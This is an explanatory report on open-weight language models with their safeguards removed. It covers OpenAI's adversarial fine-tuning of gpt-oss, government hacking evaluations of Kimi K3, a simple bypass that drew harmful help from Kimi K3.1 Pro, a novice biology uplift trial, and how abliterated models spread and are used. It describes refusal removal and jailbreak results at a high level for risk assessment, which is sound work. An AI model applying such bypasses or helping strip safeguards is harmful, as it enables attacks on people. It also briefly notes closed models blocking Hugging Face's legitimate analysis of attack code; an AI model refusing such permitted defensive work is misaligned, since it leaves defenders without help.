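Worst-case capability is the most a model can do in a dangerous field after a skilled adversary has altered it. Let C_d(M) be model M's performance on tests in field d, and let B again be the set of models that an adversary could make from M within a given budget. The worst-case capability is then

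$$C_d^{*}(M) = \max_{M' \in B} C_d(M')$$

To get close to a model's maximum capability, an adversary would remove its refusals and perhaps train it further in the relevant field. Better tools and repeated attempts can also raise a model's score without changing its weights, so a realistic test has to account for them.

Uplift, the increase in a person's ability that is due to the model, can also be written as a formula. For a task that either succeeds or fails,

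$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{model and other tools}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{other tools alone})$$

Uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, depends on the person as much as on the model. An expert who would have succeeded anyway gains nothing, and neither does a novice who can't act on the model's answers. People without the model can still search the internet, so a fair experiment compares people who have both with people who have only the internet.

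A model can comply with every request and still provide little uplift, so refusal tests alone don't measure how much it would help an attacker. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on hacking exercises in 2025, the model never refused, even before any tampering. Yet it failed to complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints.

### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

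The hacking exercises were part of a larger study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, all at OpenAI, pointed out a flaw in how developers had assessed earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3: they had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but not what an altered version could do. OpenAI's team therefore made an altered version of gpt-oss-120b before the model's release and measured what that version could do.

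They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. The budget is thousands of times what Lermen and colleagues spent on removing refusals from Llama 2, because the aim was to make the model as capable as possible, and removing refusals was only the first stage. The team did this by training the model further and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability.

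In the second stage, the team trained gpt-oss further in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, also covered AI systems that improve themselves. The team left that field out because gpt-oss was not close to the danger level there and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, toward creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, which made o3 a useful baseline. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an adversary might get from it with jailbreaks. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

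### Biology results for gpt-oss

The team ran four biology tests of its own. One was a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on it because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts, who scored roughly 20 percent. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

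The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Most of the improvement from tampering came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. OpenAI had cut some of the biology data used in pretraining by about half, with no clear effect on these scores.

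The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on another and indistinguishable from all three of the other models on a third. It was clearly ahead only on the fourth, a new set of troubleshooting questions based on unpublished protocols, and the unaltered gpt-oss was clearly ahead on that test too.

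This comparison favoured gpt-oss, since the team had not tampered with the other open-weight models or given them the same tools. Those models' worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores, so gpt-oss was probably a smaller advance than it appeared. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to what open-weight models could already do in biology. However, the study did not measure the worst-case capabilities of the other three models.

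### Hacking results and the decision to release

In cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that contestants solve by breaking into software to find a hidden string of text. Training on easier challenges raised the model's score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the five simulated networks, every model tested, including o3, scored zero without hints.

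Tampering made little difference here because there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing hardly helped either. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking itself. It had already been trained extensively in this kind of work before release, so some extra training on hacking exercises was unlikely to fix them.

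An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. The share of challenges solved at least once rises quickly while the model is solving the easy ones, then slowly once only those it very rarely solves are left. By fitting a curve to their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching a copy of the software for flaws, but much less so against a live system, where the owner might notice the failures.

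Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these findings.

The researchers also explained how they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did not try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. The results also call for caution because OpenAI was testing its own product before a launch, and the outside checks covered only biology. Even so, this was a much harder test than counting refusals, and the researchers disclosed most of the choices that could have made the model look safer than it was.

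The conclusion applied to August 2025 and depended on which other models people could download then. The researchers warned that open-weight models could eventually reach a dangerous level through a series of small improvements, without any single release standing out.

### What has overtaken gpt-oss

Stronger open-weight models appeared within months. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows some of the results as percentages of tasks solved. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed models.

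| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking flaws in web applications) | 42.2 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.6 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.2 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.9 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

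Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on every test CAISI used except Cybench. CAISI tested the models as released and did not test dangerous biology, so it did not replicate OpenAI's worst-case study. But its results show that, three months after gpt-oss came out, an adversary could have started from a model that was better at most of the tasks tested.

Newer releases have since overtaken Kimi K2 Thinking as well. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed it in July. The case for releasing gpt-oss rested on comparing it with the models then available, so that case can't justify releasing these later models, each of which needs its own assessment.

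### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot then published the weights. TechInformed reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

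The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets toward a working attack on each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

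The exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, percent | 24.4 | 32.2 | 76.2 |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better than any earlier open-weight model but far behind the best closed ones. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

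One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate, which by a standard calculation could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But even a rate of 10 percent matters if attempts are cheap. An attacker who could make 22 independent attempts at that rate would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The British institute put the cost of one full run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so 22 runs would cost around $1,000, though Kimi K3 may cost more to run.

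Real networks would be harder to attack, however. The simulation had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. At a real company, each of the 21 failed attempts would have given staff a chance to notice the attacker. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. This ability is serious, but well short of what an attacker would need to break into a well-defended organisation.

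The institutes tested the US models in the table with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks in any of these tests. The table therefore shows the gap in capability, and the gap in what the public can actually use is probably smaller, since an attacker has to get past a closed model's safeguards but has little to get past with Kimi K3.

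The assessment may also understate Kimi K3's worst-case capability. The institutes called it preliminary and tested the model on a limited set of tasks because of how Moonshot hosted it. They did not train the model further, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so a skilled adversary with the weights might get more out of it.

The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than expected from its general scores. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about developing exploits. This explanation fits the results, but the accusation is disputed and the test scores cannot confirm it, because a model would score similarly if its developer had simply put less effort into hacking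 skills.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit the next Kimi

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general programming skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond what any existing model could do.

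On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, failing twice as often as a similar version trained without these measures, which scored 90.5 percent. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the results when the company announced them.

The filtering seems to have slowed the growth of open-weight hacking ability without reversing it, as one would expect if it spares general programming skill. Moonshot also compared two versions that it had trained itself. That comparison doesn't show whether an adversary could recover the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning the published weights on hacking material, which matters more for worst-case capability.

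### When there are few refusals to remove

Suppose a model refuses a share r of dangerous requests in some field, and that its answers to the rest have an average usefulness of q. The average help per request is

$$(1-r)\,q$$

If tampering removes every refusal without changing the quality of the answers, the gain equals the share of requests the model used to refuse multiplied by the average usefulness of its answers. When a model refuses nearly everything, almost all the help it can give depends on tampering or a jailbreak. When it refuses nothing, removing refusals adds nothing. The unaltered gpt-oss refused nearly all of OpenAI's written biology questions and none of the hacking exercises.

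The leading open-weight models of mid-2026 refused few hacking requests even with their safeguards in place. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, like Kimi K3, would help to develop exploits. Britain's AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly ones that involved working out how a finished program operates, but answered after the request was repeated a few times. A defence that preserved these models' refusals perfectly would therefore have done almost nothing to prevent their misuse in hacking.

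Biology may be different. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison, which implies that it blocked some. Tampering would make the model give whatever help it withheld by blocking those questions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses far more often when people ask directly. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that it complied with only 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a simple bypass that left the weights unchanged, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent. So r was very high for direct requests but close to zero for anyone who knew the bypass, and such a person would have gained almost nothing from tampering.

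Tampering can still matter for a model that never refuses, because an adversary can also use it to make the model more capable. Further training in hacking made gpt-oss only slightly better at it. But one such attempt on one model from 2025 is weak evidence of what the same effort would achieve with a stronger model, particularly one whose developer had removed hacking material that an adversary could put back.

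### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The strongest closed models are more capable than the strongest open-weight ones, so the time it takes open-weight models to catch up gives a rough idea of when an ability will become available without a provider's controls. Let s be an open-weight model's score, t_open its release date and F(t) the best score of any closed model released by date t. The lag is

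$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - \min\{\,t : F(t) \ge s\,\}$$

that is, the time since a closed model first did as well.

AISI measured this for hacking in mid-2026, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

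Other estimates differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores about as well as closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

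Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model and test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind in overall capability. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so its lag on that test must have been more than seven months. The range in AISI's summary therefore fits DeepSeek V4-Pro only on the short tasks, though it fits GLM-5.2 on both tests.

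A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. A model six months behind is almost as good as the best if closed models improved slowly in that time, but it may be much worse if they made a sudden jump. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had ever measured, and that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that open-weight models had not yet done so.

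AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also could not tell whether they got stuck in the simulated networks because they lacked hacking skill or because they struggled with long tasks in general. Its results apply only to hacking, and no comparable estimate exists for dangerous biology, where progress in open-weight models could be faster or slower.

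Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to look for weaknesses in their own systems before an open-weight model with the same ability becomes available to everyone. But a few months is a short time to repair old software across an entire company, and low prices will also help attackers. A full run of The Last Ones cost AISI's testers roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

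### Where Llama and Mistral stand

Much of the research on tampering uses Llama and Mistral models, which are not the most capable open-weight models. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the leading open-weight models in August 2025, it chose three Chinese models and left out Llama 4, which was only four months old. Stronger models have been released several times since. An altered Llama will answer almost anything, but its answers on technical subjects are probably worse than those of a current Chinese model that refuses few requests even without tampering.

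Mistral Large 4 is much newer than Mistral 7B. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again by the week Moonshot and Mistral published the weights of K3.1 Pro and Large 4. The headline's claim that they match the frontier needs some qualification, because K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, which is weak evidence about hacking or biology, and Large 4 trails the Chinese models by Mistral's own account. Large 4 is still far more capable than Mistral 7B, so nobody can infer its worst-case capability from tampering tests on the older model.

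### A laboratory trial with novices

All of these tests measure what models can do on their own. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory, among 153 people with little or no experience of laboratory work. They describe their study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone and had to find out which methods and materials to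 use. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with access to the models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so. The measured uplift, as defined above, was −1.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

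The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because the work was so difficult. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The null result therefore rules out a very large effect on completing the sequence but not a moderate one.

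Other results suggested some benefit. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. A larger share of the group with the models also reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. These analyses are more sensitive than the main comparison, but the combined estimate was not part of the original plan.

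The participants' experience helps to explain why strong test scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while those without access came to see them as more useful.

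All the models in the trial were closed, but the results are still relevant to altered open-weight models. The providers had switched off the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology, so participants faced fewer barriers than ordinary customers. One of the models was o3, which scored about as well on SecureBio's tests as OpenAI's altered gpt-oss. If those scores reflect how much a model helps novices, gpt-oss without its safeguards would not have helped these participants much more than the models they had. Another was Opus 4. By November 2025, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking had beaten it on graduate-level science questions, so open-weight models reached roughly this level of scientific knowledge soon after the trial ended.

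The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials or avoid attention. It probably also made the models look less useful than they are, because two in five participants with access never showed a model an image of their work, and everyone had only four hours of training in how to use one. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, who could judge a model's answers and ask better questions.

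Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Mistakes in analysing sequences were one of the things that held the participants back, and since the trial, developers have built specialised biology systems that make far fewer of them.

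## How far altered models have spread and how they are used

The number of altered models shows only how many copies are available, though news reports often treat it as a measure of the danger. There is less evidence about how often people download those copies, what they use them for and whether anyone is harmed.

### Counting the copies

Published counts of altered models on Hugging Face in 2026 differ more than fourfold. NPR reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 in July, covering three labels that all mean a model has lost its safeguards. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism found over 29,000 repositories in late September, each of which is a page that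 holds the files for one or more models.

Two academic counts are older but explain their methods in detail. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from about 1,200 models they knew to be uncensored and traced which models and datasets other models had been built from. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "role-play".

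| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 600 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
| About March 2025 | 11,598 | Models without working safeguards, altered or not | Lin and colleagues |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching a broad list of keywords | Sokhansanj |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags | Stokel-Walker |
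| September 2026 | over 29,000 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | CBS News |
| About October 2026 | over 8,000 | Search results for "abliterated" | CBS News |

The three counts that cover only abliterated models are consistent with each other and show rapid growth. The July count covers more labels than the May count, so it should be much higher. It may be low because it includes only models with one of the tags, whereas a search can also match names. Tech Against Terrorism counted any model advertised as free of safeguards, however they were removed. The broad counts rose from 8,608 to over 29,000 in a year, but they come from different searches, so the true growth could have been much smaller.

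Repositories also outnumber distinct models. About three-quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies, which store another model's weights less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Several people may upload compressed copies of the same altered model. If the proportion was the same in September 2026, around 7,400 of the 29,000 repositories held something other than a compressed copy. This rough estimate suggests that people have separately altered thousands of models, not tens of thousands.

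Some of the models counted as "uncensored" had never been tampered with. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list is the original base version of Mistral 7B, and the next two are versions that Mistral itself tuned to follow instructions. These three are on the list because they had little or no refusal training to begin with.

Uploaders choose their own labels, but tests suggest that the labels are mostly accurate. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models they had classed as uncensored. On average, these models answered 69 percent of the requests without using a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23 percent for 22 ordinary models. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on a different set of 50 requests. They complied with 80 percent, compared with 19 percent for five unaltered models. Many altered models therefore still refuse some requests, perhaps because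 their makers put less effort into removing refusals than the *TamperBench* researchers did.

Llama was the most common starting point in Lin and colleagues' data. Among the 5,294 models whose architecture they could identify, 2,820 used Llama's and 1,158 used Mistral's. Sokhansanj found that people were turning to newer models and that Qwen's share of altered models rose from 17 to 32 percent after March 2025.

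Hugging Face told CBS News that it moderates continually and acts against models that break its content policy. It removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker reports that many others remained in November. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other sites.

### Altered versions within days

Journalists at the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a publicly available program and no specialist hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the altered model then responded on topics the original had refused to discuss. The article gives no refusal rate or measure of the model's general ability, so the test does not show how useful the altered model would be.

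Abliteration already took little compute in 2024, but users had to understand the method. Now a program can apply it for them, which probably explains much of the tenfold rise in abliterated models that NPR reported.

Altered versions also appear soon after a model's release. The developer of the program that the Financial Times used said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Tech Against Terrorism told CBS News that altered versions of popular open-weight models go online in less than three days. In summer 2026, the organization found what uploaders described as altered versions of an Alibaba model within a day of the model's release. Its researchers ran one on a laptop, and it answered requests about weapons.

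Very large models are harder to alter well. Removing refusals has been demonstrated on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, according to a Combating Terrorism Center article by the founder of Tech Against Terrorism. The article adds that abliteration is uncertain at this scale and often makes the model worse.

### What downloads measure

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models up to September 2025. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a much higher total of around 179 million. But about 40 percent of those downloads were of seven unaltered original releases: the three Mistral models and four older ones (GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo).

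The developer of the removal program says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total, or about 3,700 per model on average. The Irish Times reported these figures, but they are the developer's own, and he has an obvious interest in showing that his program is popular.

Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone may download the same model again for each new computer or rented server, so the number of users could be far below the number of downloads. It could also be higher, because one person can download a model and offer it to thousands of others through a website.

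In Sokhansanj's data, 1,303 accounts uploaded altered models, but 20 of them supplied 86 percent of the downloads. Most users apparently take a ready-made copy from a prolific uploader, so they don't need to know how to alter a model themselves.

More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware, and the most common model size was about 8 billion parameters. Most altered models available in 2025 were therefore much smaller than the ones government institutes later tested for hacking ability, so a large number of copies doesn't mean that many people were running a highly capable model.

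### Paid access to larger models

Hardware used to limit who could run the largest altered models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Less than a year later, Abliteration, a company in Palo Alto, began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models at hacking. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use the model through a web browser or an API. Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026) reports that the company added a cheaper model, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October 2026.

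Customers of such a service don't need the hardware or skill to alter a model themselves. In July, weeks before the service opened in California, the Combating Terrorism Center warned that someone might offer an altered frontier model from a country with permissive laws.

Hosting companies can monitor their customers, but Abliteration advertises that it keeps none of its customers' inputs or outputs. SC Media reports that the company had not introduced robust identity checks. Abliteration does offer a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, and it says it is working on preventing violence.

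The company presents its service as a tool for defenders, who can use it to imitate attackers and find weaknesses first. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced testing of their clients' defences, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Wright reports that the technology news site TechCrunch found the service would write code to steal saved passwords and would help with growing a dangerous pathogen. This doesn't prove that the biological advice was any good, but users can check code more easily.

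In September, Anthropic reported that it had removed GLM-5.3's safeguards and that the altered model no longer refused the requests in its tests. It concluded that state and non-state actors would likely use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real-world harm. Independent researchers have found similar test results in other models. The conclusion, however, is a forecast from a company whose closed models compete with open-weight ones.

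### Sexual role-play, hacking and fraud

Most documented services built on uncensored models are sexual. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that seemed to offer text generation without restrictions and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of these, 52 used at least one uncensored open model. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling, and some offered more than one. The researchers call all three malicious, but sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries, so these numbers overstate the amount of crime.

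One of the role-play sites, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and ran altered versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B under names that hid their origin. According to reports cited by Lin and colleagues, it had hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The site forbids such scenarios and had begun to remove them, but some users found ways around the rules.

Six of the 52 sites used an altered version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Their operators may not have needed to remove any refusals, because Mistral also published a base version with no refusal training. The same is true of Muah.AI's two models, though anyone who started from Llama 3's chat version would have had to tamper with it.

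A malicious service does not always need a model whose safeguards have been removed. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, claimed that it ran on GPT-J, an open model released before refusal training became common. If so, they had no safeguard to remove, though they may have trained the model further for their own purposes.

Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted an application, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. NPR describes a similar exchange on a cybercrime forum, in which one user wanted to get past a model's guardrails to make scam calls and another recommended a program for removing guardrails. The exchange shows that some would-be fraudsters know about tampering, but not that either person went on to defraud anyone with an altered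 model.

The researchers classed 14 of 229 open-source applications on GitHub as malicious. One of the 14 imitated Adolf Hitler, and its developer had made it by fine-tuning Pythia, a small base model, on Hitler's speeches and writings. Pythia had no refusal training, so the fine-tuning added extremist content but did not remove a safeguard.

### Terrorist and extremist use

In its October 2026 report, Tech Against Terrorism identified one extremist chatbot and said it had found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. CBS News, which reported the findings, did not say which model the chatbot ran on, so it is unclear whether its makers had to tamper with one.

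The organisation's founder had given a very different impression in July, when he wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center that the organisation's incident tracker held more than 30 cases in which AI had given operational help with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The two statements are compatible if the October one refers only to altered models, which is the most likely reading, and the tracker covers every kind of AI. A link to a death doesn't mean the attack would have failed without AI.

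GNET (2026), the publication of a research network on extremism and technology, likewise reports that terrorists have used AI for recruitment and attack planning since at least 2023, and that groups have repeatedly exploited frontier models. Some groups have evidently found ordinary chatbots useful despite the safeguards, so these cases are not evidence that terrorists depend on tampering.

One reported case may involve an altered model. The Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" for technical information about explosives. NPR reports that the account comes from the user. "Uncensored" could mean an abliterated model, a base model or a website's advertising slogan. Nobody has reported that the user carried out an attack. The case is too uncertain to contradict Tech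 Against Terrorism's finding.

None of these accounts traces a measured injury or financial loss to a model that someone had to alter first. The Muah.AI case comes closest to documented harm, but it is unclear what tampering contributed to it.

### What outsiders can observe

Altered models are hard to monitor, which makes the absence of confirmed cases less reassuring. Anthropic could detect suspected weapons work on Claude in 2026 because it runs the service, but when someone runs an altered model on a private computer, no provider has a record of it.

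Suppose that people misuse altered models in N separate cases, and each case has an independent chance d of becoming public. The probability that none of them does is

$$(1-d)^N$$

If each case had a 1 percent chance of being discovered, 100 cases would all stay hidden 37 percent of the time. If the chance were 50 percent, as it might be on a closely monitored service, even five cases would all stay hidden only 3 percent of the time. Nobody has measured this chance for either kind of model, so these numbers are only illustrations. They show why finding no cases on private computers is much weaker evidence that none exist than finding none on a service whose provider is looking for them.

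Comparing counts of known misuse for closed and altered models is misleading because misuse of closed models leaves more evidence. Closed models could account for most recorded cases even if people misused altered models just as often.

Private use can still come to light when police find a model on a seized computer, or when criminals boast or ask for advice on forums that researchers read. If altered models had played an important part in many attacks, some cases would probably have surfaced. Planning that led nowhere, or a fraud in which nobody examined the offender's computer, would be much easier to miss.

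The Combating Terrorism Center article also points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. NPR reports that the best-known removal program has gained popularity on GitHub since February 2026. Many of the cases it might have contributed to would therefore not have reached court by the end of that year.

The same article argues that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain, and that a private altered model fits this well. That is a good reason to expect some use. But the article also accepts that organisations adopt AI slowly and that terrorist groups are not obviously quicker. It puts more weight on people who radicalise themselves online, who are especially hard to observe if they use a model at home.

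Tech Against Terrorism has asked governments to track the distribution of altered models. Consistent counts would make the growth in supply clearer but would provide little information about what happens after a download.

### Defensive and other legitimate uses

The best-documented defensive use of open-weight models is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack on its servers. CBS News reports that closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the company's attempts to take apart the attackers' code, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead.

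This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need models that will handle hostile code, but weaker evidence that they need to tamper with them, since CBS News does not say that anyone had altered the models Hugging Face used. The leading open-weight models of mid-2026 refused few hacking requests even without tampering. Tampering would be more useful to a defender whose only suitable model refused the work.

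The incident strengthened the industry's case for open models. Help Net Security reported that Nvidia and other technology companies formed an alliance to promote the use of open models in cybersecurity, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those used by attackers. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

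Other legitimate uses involve altered models more directly. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and research cybersecurity. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. Both men also warn about the dangers of these models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the benefits. But they described only possible uses, and neither gave a measured result.

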